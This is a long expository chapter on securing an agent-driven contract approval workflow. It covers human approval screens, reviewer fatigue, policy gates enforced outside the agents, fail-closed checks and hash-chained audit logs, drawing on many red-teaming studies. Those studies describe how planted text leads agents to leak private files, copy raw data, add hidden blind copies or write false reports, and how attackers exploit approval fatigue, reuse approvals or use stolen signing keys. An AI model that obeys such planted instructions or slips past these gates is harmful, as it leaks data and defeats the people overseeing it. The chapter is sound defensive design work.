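ASU lets an approver allow similar actions in advance. The approver can let a few details vary within limits, such as an amount up to a cap. The permission fixes all other details, always including recipients and accounts, and has an expiry date and a maximum number of uses.

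Whether this option is safer depends on the approver. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. When the approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, the option lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 0%. When the approver often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses. These figures are based on assumed error rates and 20 trials each, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

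The company could offer such a permission for small price adjustments with an existing supplier, up to a fixed total and for one quarter. A new bank account would always need a fresh approval.

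## What a human approver needs to see

Binding ensures that the company files the version the signer approved, but it doesn't help if that version was already wrong. If version 7 of the €40,000 amendment lists a false bank account and the signer overlooks it, every check on the approval record passes and the money goes to the wrong account.

A human signature adds security only if the signer can notice faults that the agents missed and no agent can produce the approval. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then verified their owner's identity by asking the owner's chat account, which an attacker may have controlled. A "yes" in a chat that agents can write to is just as unreliable, because an agent could have typed it.

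Even a genuine approval may add little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers caught 6. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an employee who signs a contract.

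Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Still, the figures are some reason to ask the signer to approve the whole amendment once instead of approving each step.

### Which documents need a human signature

Let p be the chance that a document reaches the signer with a harmful fault, c the share of such faults that the signer catches, L the loss from signing one, and T the cost of the signer's time. Ignoring sound documents that the signer wrongly refuses, a human review is worth its cost if

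p × c × L > T.

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs €20, and one document in 1,000 arrives with such a fault. If the signer catches three quarters of these faults, a review is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds about €27,000, close to the approver agent's limit of €25,000. If the signer catches only 45%, the threshold rises to about €44,000, and reviewing the €40,000 amendment costs more than it can be expected to save.

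A threshold based on value alone is easy to avoid by splitting a contract into smaller amendments. The permission table's limit per contract and year catches two amendments of €20,000 each, but not if someone dates one in December and the other in January, or uses a second contract with the same supplier. A better rule adds up all amendments for that supplier over the past twelve months. If S is that sum and a the new amount, the approver agent may sign only if

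S + a ≤ €25,000.

With a cumulative limit, the first €20,000 passes, but the second brings the total to €40,000 and goes to the human signer. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests, splitting a payment to avoid review always worked without such a limit and never worked with one. The total should count only increases, because a credit elsewhere in the amendment could otherwise hide a large charge.

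Monetary value is also a poor measure of some losses. An amendment that costs nothing may give the supplier access to customer data. The company should therefore require a human signature before any confidential text leaves the company, whatever the amount involved.

A person should also approve actions that the company can't undo. The company can correct a wrong entry in its own archive, but it can't take back a contract it has sent to a supplier or easily recover a payment. A person should always approve actions that involve a new bank account or a first-time recipient. The approver agent can handle small amendments that use the company's own template and go to a known address.

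### An experiment with four approval displays

The display affects how many faults an approver catches. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so an approver can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

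The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
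| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display put the user's restriction at the top and showed in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice data and was about to go to the auditor. It linked this information to the steps behind it, but didn't indicate whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

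Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The plain log lowered unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt, and the new layout lowered them by another 8.3. After statistical adjustment, the layout's estimated benefit was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the layout may have made no difference. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly with fuller displays.

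Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the log and the new layout each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Real signers rarely see a bad request and may stop expecting one, so they would probably do worse than these volunteers.

The experiment also assumed that the stated consequence was correct. In a separate test, the program that produces these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A signer who reads only the summary could miss the rest, so the approval screen has to link to the contract text.

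Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether an approval screen helps them judge an agent's work correctly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a clearer display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Generating the display from the action

Adding detail to an approval request doesn't help the approver if a misled agent writes that detail. A trusted display avoids this problem by using program code to generate the approval view from the action that will actually run, without using an agent's summary.

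Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built an approval display for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself, compares them with the user's instruction, and marks any recipient or amount the user never mentioned. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't change it, and refusal is the default. When the agent submits the form, code checks that the recipient and amount are still the ones the user approved.

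In one of the 24 test scenarios, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers 5,000 to a stranger's account. A conventional confirmation repeats the label and asks whether to save the draft, while the card shows a transfer, the stranger's address and the amount.

The main test consisted of 293 trials with five models, mostly Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b:

| Confirmation | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
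|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program played the user, and with the card it refused every action that the card marked as risky. The 0% therefore shows that the card exposed all these attacks, not that people would have refused them. The 72% similarly depends on the assumption that users approve an action when its label looks harmless.

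Kodathala and colleagues tested the idea on language models, which companies already use as approvers. They showed 15 models 23 attacks, either in the agent's own words or on a card generated by code. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card. In one attack, the agent sent a report to the right person with a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved this when they saw the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, and refused it when they saw the card. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, or about 2% excluding refusals caused by placeholder text in the test material.

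These results support giving the approver agent the same code-generated view for amendments of up to €25,000. Removing the agent's explanation from the card made no clear difference to the 15 models. But in a simulation of an approver who believes whatever the agent writes, 54% of attacks succeeded when the card included the explanation and 5% when it didn't. With the explanation, the card stopped no more attacks than the agent's description alone. The workflow tool should therefore leave the author agent's cover note out of the view.

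The code also has to handle text formatted to mislead. Kodathala and colleagues' card makes invisible characters visible and lists every recipient in its title, so a long blank passage can't push the important part off the screen.

### How many documents one person can review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. In a test by Anthropic, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

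Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without the user checking each one. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Some evidence of fatigue also comes from ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it.

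A company can estimate in advance whether its signer has enough time. Suppose a signer receives 40 documents a day and has two hours to review them, or three minutes each. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a typical decision with the fullest display took 33.2 seconds. If each changed clause takes that long, a document with five changes needs 2 minutes and 46 seconds for those alone, leaving 14 seconds for the recipient, the objections and anything the signer wants to look up. At ten minutes per document, the signer can review 12 a day, so the company needs four signers, or thresholds that send this signer at most 12 documents a day.

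Sending more documents to a tired signer can make the company less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every fault in the first C reviews and then gets worse. For review number n after that, the share caught is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)).

With C = 12, the signer would catch only 44% of faults by the fortieth document. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, with C = 25. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Both figures are high because the program that rated the risk was weak. The rate of decline is assumed, not measured in real people, so the company should use the model to understand the risk and not to set an exact limit.

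An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such floods in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could measure it. Their own system allows one open request per session, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after three refusals. In simulations with an imperfect human approver, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, so limits help but don't solve the problem. The workflow tool should apply similar limits and hold requests when the signer's daily quota is full.

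Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, as does the code-review study. Rotation also spreads practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in. Someone who only signs contracts may lose the skill to spot a bad clause, so signers should sometimes draft contracts, though never the ones they sign.

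### The approval screen for the amendment

For version 7, code could generate a screen like this:

| Part of the screen | What the signer sees | Where the code gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The company will owe the supplier €40,000 more. Other amendments for this supplier in the past twelve months: none | Price table and earlier contracts |
| Changes since the last approved version | Clause 2, new services. Price annex, €40,000 added. Old and new wording side by side | Comparison with the signed contract |
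| Origin of each change | Clause 2: company template, filled in by the author agent. Price: supplier's email, unverified | Version history and labels |
| Buyer's conditions | Total of at most €40,000: met. Payment after 60 days: met. Liability unchanged: legal agent's finding, with both clauses | Buyer's form, program checks and review findings |
| Objections | None open. The head of legal overruled one about the notice period, for the reason shown | Workflow tool |
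| Recipient | The supplier's usual address, with no copies to anyone else | Supplier's record and the pending action |
| Actions | File version 7, which the company can correct later. Send it to the supplier, which it can't undo | Pending actions |

The effect comes first because a signer short of time may not read further. The wording of each change links to the full contract and to its source, so the signer can check a suspicious clause without searching for it. Exercises where signers trace how a clause came about can show whether these links are good enough.

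If the signer has already approved an earlier version of the amendment, the screen also shows what has changed since. For version 8, that would be a single line with the old and new bank accounts.

An overruled objection is more useful to the signer than three green ticks from the reviewing agents, because it shows where reasonable reviewers disagreed. The signer already knows that the agents passed the amendment, since the workflow tool wouldn't have sent it otherwise. The approval screen also shouldn't open with the ticks, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

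The signer should be able to send the amendment back as easily as approve it, and no button should approve several documents at once. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people responded to deception by a compromised agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. So if the bank account has changed, the screen could block approval until the signer has confirmed the new account with the supplier. It could also show the phone number from the old contract, not the one in the latest email.

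## Enforcing the checks outside the agents

An approval screen protects the company only if no agent can act without the approval. A prompt can't guarantee this, because it is "a request, not an enforcement mechanism" (Jing, 2026, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*). Suppose the company relies only on the archive agent's prompt to forbid sending out a contract without a valid approval record. If planted text in the amendment persuades the agent to ignore that instruction, nothing stops it from sending the contract.

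Jing told GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 computer operations five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure overstates the problem because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, never refused anything, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers, as instructed. The models' inconsistency is better evidence for enforcing the checks outside the agents. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, judgments of the same operation agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

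A prompt rule also has to hold every time. If it fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A rule that holds 95% of the time has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 emails. The prompt warnings tested in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) were much less reliable. With a warning, the share of attacks in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed planted instructions fell from 86% to 55%. For the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell only from 67% to 65%.

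*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) points out that a rule in an agent's prompt offers no protection once an attacker has taken over the agent, because the rule exists only inside the compromised system. Companies should still put their rules in prompts, since an agent that knows them wastes less time on requests that will fail.

### What makes a check mandatory

A policy gate is ordinary program code that runs outside the agents and allows or blocks each consequential action. Its checks are mandatory if every path to the action passes through the gate, agents cannot alter the gate, and the gate blocks the action when it cannot determine whether to allow it.

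The approval pauses in common agent toolkits do not block every action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six toolkits, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can pause before an action and wait for a person, but in all five, another action that the agent had started in the same step went ahead during the pause. The contract chain would have this problem if the archive agent tried to file the amendment and email it to the supplier in one step. The signer would refuse the request to approve the filing, but the email would already have been sent.

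When Khan ran live models on unmodified toolkits, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which didn't expose the gap, so a company could use such a toolkit for months without noticing it. Khan's repair is a gate outside the toolkit that every action has to pass. It stopped all the violations Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change.

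Such a gate works only if the agents have no way around it. In the contract chain, only the program behind the gate should hold the credentials for the mail server and the archive. An agent with its own email account can bypass every check on outgoing contracts. A company can look for ways around the gate by listing every account that can send, sign or file a document.

The company has to store the gate's code, rules and settings where no agent can change them. Jing also keeps digests of the code and rules out of the agent's reach, so that later changes can be detected. Only people should change the rules, and nobody who submits contracts should be able to do so alone.

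A gate fails closed if it refuses whenever it cannot reach a decision, for example because the approval database does not respond or a document has no label. Let each of the gate's checks c₁, …, cₙ return yes, no or unknown. The gate then allows an action only if

c₁ = c₂ = … = cₙ = yes.

A check should fail closed, meaning that it blocks an action unless it can confirm that the action is allowed. Programmers can easily get this wrong. For example, a rule that refuses a contract if the signer has withdrawn approval will let the contract through when the lookup fails. The rule should instead allow the contract only if the lookup confirms that the approval is still in force. Jing tested a gate built to fail closed by introducing 32 faults, such as a missing rule file or a log that the gate could not write to. The gate failed closed in 87.5% of them.

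Failing closed also means a broken database can stop every contract. The company should decide beforehand who may act during an outage, such as the human signer. The workflow tool should never skip a check on its own because a deadline is near.

### A release request, step by step

Suppose the signer has approved version 7 of the €40,000 amendment, and the archive agent asks for it to go to the supplier. The agent can't export documents and has no access to the mail server, so it can only submit a request. The gate, which is part of the workflow tool, handles it as follows:

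1. It reads the request as a form with fixed fields: the action, the document and version, the recipient and the approval number. It ignores any explanation the agent adds.
2. It identifies the agent from its account, whatever the request says about the sender, and checks that this role may ask for a signed contract to go out.
3. It fetches the facts itself. The file comes from the repository, the address from the supplier's record and the approval from the workflow tool's own store. The agent has supplied only reference numbers, so it can't pass off a false amount or a forged clearance.
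4. It applies the rules. The approval record must cover this version, this action and this recipient, the signer's limit must cover the amount, and someone must have released the text for the supplier.
5. It allows the request, refuses it or puts it to a person. A first-time recipient, for example, always goes to a person. If nobody answers before the deadline, the request fails.
6. If the gate allows the request, a separate program that holds the mail credentials checks the file and the approval once more, marks the approval as used and sends the contract.

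If planted text causes the archive agent to name a different recipient, the request fails at step 4. The gate can block the request without detecting the planted text or determining why the address changed.

The form in step 1 makes requests easier to check because a free-form command can express the same action in many ways. One of Jing's variants accepted only structured requests and let through 4 of 18 attacks, but that sample is too small to show how much the form helped. Such a gate is also cheap to run because it uses no model, whereas the three models in Jing's prompt test cost $0.22 per decision on average.

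### Jing's test of separated duties

Jing's system divides the work among four roles. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate checks it against 17 rules, an executor rechecks the approval and carries out the action, and an auditor reviews the log. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get past the rules by expressing an action differently, 31 attempts to misuse an approval or change something after it is granted, and the 32 deliberate faults.

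Jing compared eight variants of the system, and the table shows four of them. Five of the disguised attacks could not have run on any system, so the first column of results covers the other 117.

| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
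| All four roles | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The best-known result, the fall in attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%, applies only to the disguised attacks. The complete system still permitted almost a quarter of the openly dangerous operations. As in the prompt test, Jing counted a request for human approval as permission, so an attentive person could have stopped some of those operations.

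The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. It is part of the operating system and limits which folders a program can change, however the command is written. The gate's rules missed some unusual ways of writing a file's location, but the sandbox restricts the location itself. The access rights of the repository and the mail server protect the contract chain in a similar way. If an unusually worded request gets past the gate's rules, it should still reach an account that can't write to the archive or send mail.

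The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks on a copy of the real system. The sandbox's effect was measurable in 66 of them, and 5 of those 66 attacks succeeded (7.6%). The two rates agree partly by luck, because the simulation also predicted five successes but none of the five that occurred. More convincing evidence comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox, which stopped 45 attacks that got through when it was off. One of the five successful attacks exposed a real gap in the sandbox, which failed to prevent a deletion on a different drive.

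The gate refused none of the 54 ordinary tasks, but the sandbox wrongly blocked six because its limits differed from the gate's. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let programs change. A contract chain would have the same problem if the gate allowed the archive agent to file in a new folder but nobody had given the agent's account access to it.

#### Defects that only testing found

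Jing found four defects in the system, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. In an early version, the gate compared an approval with the text of the request, not with the file that would run, so someone could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. In two of seven such tests, the replacement ran and deleted a decoy. After Jing added a check of the file just before execution, the system blocked 90.3% of the 31 approval attacks, up from 61.3%.

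The system also accepted approvals that someone had already used. It blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and all of them once Jing had made approvals valid for a single use. This defect was hard to see because the log showed an ordinary, correct decision each time. Another defect made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused the gate to refuse every request of two kinds, which resembled strictness. (The fourth defect lost log entries.)

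Aljumaily and colleagues show that the number of attacks such code blocks depends heavily on what it checks. They tested four versions of a gate on the same 33 attack variants. A version that checked only which tool an agent wanted to use would have admitted 27. A version with simple checks on the details of the request would have admitted 18, and one with thorough checks would have admitted 6. A version that limited permissions to what the current task needed would have admitted 1.

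The simple and the thorough checks did about equally well against attackers who never varied the form of their requests, so an ordinary test would not show which kind a company has. A simple check might, for example, find the supplier's address in the recipient list and overlook a second address next to it.

Jing tested file and command operations on one Windows computer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the gate would perform on contracts. Jing also did not test several agents working together against the gate. The approval defects are more likely to occur in document workflows too, because these store and check approvals in much the same way.

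### A compromised validator and a stolen key

A gate should also hold when an attacker controls the agent that reviews the work. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, by Safin and colleagues, tested this in a chain of four components. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, a validator and an executor, which could change a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and validator ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model. The test used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each one three times.

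The main attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and signed its approvals with the system's real key. Every unsafe action ran when there was no gate. With a gate in front of the executor, no unsafe action ran and all the safe tasks went through, even though the validator still approved everything.

The gate checked the signature on each approval and then checked whether its own policy permitted the action. When Safin and colleagues tested the two checks separately, the signature check alone worked no better than having no gate, and the policy check alone worked as well as both together. A signature shows only that the signer had the key, and in this test the attacker had it. The researchers ran the 60 tasks once for this comparison and did not test an attacker without the key, against whom the signature check should help.

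Suppose an attacker controls the approver agent in the contract chain and uses its key to approve the €40,000 amendment. The signature is valid, but the gate refuses the approval because its rules limit this agent to €25,000. The gate would accept a €20,000 amendment if it were the first that year. The rules limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key, but they don't prevent approvals within the agent's limits.

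The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the first policy used the same labels that the researchers later used to grade the results. That test could show only that the gate enforced its policy. The researchers then wrote a separate list of permitted actions without using those labels and got the same result. But they also wrote the tasks, and a company's rules will rarely fit its cases so well.

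#### Filtering false claims before review

A second attack planted a document that falsely claimed the task had already been approved. The claim never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but it did lead the validator to block 49.1% of legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues then placed a filter before the validator, using the same model to remove claims of earlier approval. This cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7.4%.

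With the filter on, the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the gate stopped them all. Such a filter therefore suits a chain that already has a gate. The filter can remove text but can't approve anything, so its mistakes don't release a document.

The filter found 97.2% of the planted claims, but these were easy to spot. A subtler claim might get past both the filter and the validator. The test also used only 60 tasks and one model, so it only roughly estimates how often a reviewer would block good work. Without the filter, the plausible range for that rate was 28% to 70%.

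Fokou tested a gate by sending 280 harmful requests directly to it, with no agent involved. The default version blocked 98.9% of them and refused no legitimate request in the test. It decides most cases with fixed rules and uses a model for some that need more context. Fokou wrote both the gate and the test, but this is a good method for a company to copy because the result doesn't depend on how well the agent's current model resists manipulation.

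### What a gate cannot judge

Suppose version 7 costs €40,000, sets payment after 60 days, leaves the liability clause unchanged and has a valid approval, but adds a clause that renews the contract automatically for five years. The buyer never thought to forbid this, and the signer overlooked the clause, although the approval screen showed it as new. All of the gate's checks work correctly, and it sends the contract.

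A gate can enforce only the requirements written into its policy, as *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, states directly. Mathematical proofs do not remove this limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses "certified" only relative to fixed checks or stated statistical assumptions, and states that the term does not mean safety in general.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured the problem by running 156 attacks on each of several real models, across 13 tasks, with a gate that limited permissions to the current task. Qwen2.5-7B tried to carry out the attacker's action in 84% of the attacks, and the gate let 7.7% of all attacks through. These all came from one task, in which the agent had to report a pressure reading and planted text made it write a false report. The gate allowed this because the task permitted writing the report, and checking the recipient or the file name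 would not have helped.

A detector model that looked for planted instructions did better on this task. Combined with marks on all outside text, it stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-7B, including the false reports, without reducing the number of completed tasks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same detector to the gate cut completed tasks from 71% to 44%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone who rewrites an attack until it succeeds. A company can use a detector to catch some attacks that the gate lets through, but shouldn't weaken the gate because it has one.

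A gate can also look up facts that are wrong. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns a false address to a gate that follows its lookup rule correctly. In the contract chain, the supplier's record serves as the directory, so changes to it need their own author and approver.

Gates can make a system more useful. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 50% of ordinary tasks without a gate and 71% with one, because the gate stopped the model's own unauthorized actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that small checks before an action can help an agent complete more tasks by preventing it from silently corrupting records it needs later. Such a check might help EntCollabBench's agents, which created duplicate records when they couldn't find the right one.

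### GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub uses a similar separation in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents to answer problem reports or propose code changes. It became generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

The design described in GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in an isolated environment with read-only access, and a firewall lets it reach only listed websites. It never holds passwords or access tokens, because separate programs add these to its calls.

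The agent can post a comment or propose a change only by placing the text in a buffer. Once the agent has finished, ordinary code checks that the workflow permits this kind of change and that the number stays within the company's limit, such as three proposed changes per run. The code also removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds a second agent, which has no write access and looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If this agent finds nothing, separate jobs with narrow write permissions publish the result.

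With the buffer, the checks can cover all of an agent's proposed changes before any take effect, which is an advantage over judging requests one at a time. But the agent can't react to the result of a change in the same run. The buffer suits a contract chain, where each agent finishes its part before the next one starts.

The second agent is a weaker check than the code. By default it runs on the same model as the first, so the two may miss the same problems. However, it can only stop a change, and if it breaks down, the workflow stops and publishes nothing, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. The same page explains how a workflow's author can switch this check off.

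Security therefore depends heavily on how a company sets up each workflow. InfoQ notes that the protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permissions or add their own jobs. GitHub's documentation also says that checking an agent's output does not make up for wrongly assigned permissions.

In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* that an agent with too much read access can leak private files. Levi works for Noma Security, a company that sells protection for agents. The agent Levi tested could read an organisation's private repositories and post public comments. An outsider only had to open a problem report in a public repository. The agent followed the text in the report and posted the contents of a private file in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards against this failed after Levi tried several variations.

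The leak occurred through a single comment, which was a permitted kind of change, so limits on the type and number of changes could not catch it. The problem was where the text had come from. Labels and the narrow read rights in the permission table address this.

### Which checks belong to code, to a model and to a person

Code should answer every question it can settle from the company's own records. A model is useful for questions that require understanding the text. Its findings should be able to stop a contract but not release one without the gate. A person has to decide what the company is willing to accept and confirm facts that the company's records can't prove.

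For the €40,000 amendment, this gives the following division:

| Question | Code | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this agent make this request? | Checks the account, the role and the document's state | Not needed | Sets the permissions in advance |
| Is this the approved version, and is the approval still valid? | Compares the file with the approval record | Not needed | Can withdraw the approval |
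| Who has to sign? | Adds up the supplier's amendments over twelve months | Not needed | Sets the limits in advance |
| Does the text meet the buyer's conditions? | Adds up the price table and compares the payment term | The legal agent looks for clauses that override the payment term, and compares the liability clauses | Decides disputed objections |
| Does it contain terms that nobody asked for? | Marks every difference from the signed contract and the template | The legal agent explains the effect of each new clause | The signer decides whether to accept them |
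| Is the price reasonable? | Compares the total with the budget | The finance agent compares it with other suppliers' prices | The buyer decides whether it is worth paying |
| Does the supplier gain access to data or systems? | Compares the listed systems with those in the signed contract | The security agent looks for access that a clause grants indirectly | Approves any new access |
| May this text leave the company? | Checks the labels and searches for figures from the price list | Not needed | Releases the final text |
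| Is a new bank account genuine? | Detects the change and blocks approval | Not needed | Calls the supplier on the number in the old contract |

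## Archiving the document and keeping a reliable record

Once the gate allows the filing, version 7 of the €40,000 amendment goes into the archive with its approval record and history. The company may need these records years later, for example if the supplier disputes the agreed terms. The permission table already stops the archive agent from editing or deleting them. The agent also shouldn't make filing decisions that can have the same effect as an edit or deletion.

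The most obvious mistake is to file the wrong version. If version 2, in which payment is still due after 30 days, is filed with the approval of version 7, the company's own archive supports the wrong payment term. Binding the approval to version 7 prevents this.

A document's retention class determines how long the company keeps it. If the agent wrongly files the amendment as routine correspondence, records staff may delete it after a year, correctly following the company's rules. The company then can't prove that the supplier accepted the new terms, even if the agents and the signer checked them carefully.

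A lowered secrecy label takes effect at once. If the document's history includes the finance agent's confidential price comparison and the archive agent labels the whole file "internal", every employee and agent with access to internal documents can read other suppliers' prices. Throughout the review, the labels had kept those prices out of the contract.

Code can derive the retention class from the contract template and copy each file's label from the repository, so neither decision needs a language model. The agent can write a description for later searches and suggest links to related contracts. It may also propose a different class or label, but a person should decide. Data-protection law may require the company to delete personal data, so longer retention isn't always safer.

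In many storage systems, permission to write a file includes permission to overwrite one with the same name, so the archive should reject reused record numbers and store any correction as a new record that points to the old one. The administrators who run the archive shouldn't also control its activity log, since they could then change a contract and remove the evidence.

The history should come from entries the workflow tool wrote at the time, not from a summary by the archive agent, because a summary might leave out an overruled objection. Jing cites industry guidance that each entry should record the agent, the human who authorised it, the data it used, how secret that data was, the operation, the result of the policy check and the time.

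### A log that reveals tampering

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the code before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and H computes a digest, the code is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

This toy method computes each entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the document's version number and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. The last column shows the codes that result if someone later changes entry 1 to version 8.

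| Entry | Event | Calculation | Code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The signer approves version 7 | 3 × 0 + 7 | 07 | 08 |
| 2 | The workflow tool files version 7 | 3 × 7 + 7 | 28 | 31 |
| 3 | The workflow tool sends version 7 to the supplier | 3 × 28 + 7 | 91 | 00 |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 1, its stored code (07) no longer matches. If the forger also corrects that code, entry 2 no longer matches. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every code, but the chain then ends in 00 instead of 91. If the company has kept the 91 somewhere the forger can't reach, for instance by sending the latest code to its auditors every evening, it will notice the difference. The company can also use that copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. Entries added since the last copy don't have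 this protection.

(The toy method is easy to fool, because many different entries lead to the same two digits. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a second entry with the same code.)

The chain detects a change but can't restore the original text, so the company also needs a backup. The law may also require the company to delete personal data from an entry, which would break the chain. To avoid this, the company can store the text separately and include only its digest in the chain.

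A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an agent sends the contract from an email account that bypasses the gate, the log has no entry for it and every code is still correct. To find such gaps, the company has to compare the log with independent records, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. It can also look for incomplete sequences, as Jing's auditor does when it checks whether each action has entries for the decision, the execution, the receipt and the close-out. If an approved filing has no receipt, the company needs to find out why.

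The chain also does not show whether an entry was true when the tool wrote it. If the legal agent wrongly reports that the liability clause is unchanged, the log preserves the false report. If a thief approves version 8 with the signer's credentials, the log records an approval by the signer. A valid chain is therefore not evidence that the contract was sound, though these entries still help an investigator work out who relied on the false information.

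### Lost entries and slow searches

A log can lose entries even when no one attacks it. Jing measured this in a log that several programs wrote to at the same time. With two programs, 9.66% of the records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were damaged. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so only a separate check could show that the log was incomplete.

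The same situation arises when three agents reviewing in parallel deliver their verdicts together. If each agent writes one verdict every ten minutes, their writes will probably collide far less often than those of programs in a stress test, but even one lost entry can cause harm. A lost verdict only delays the amendment, because the workflow tool never counts a missing verdict as a pass. But if the lost entry is the signer's withdrawal of an approval, a tool that relies on the log will still file the contract.

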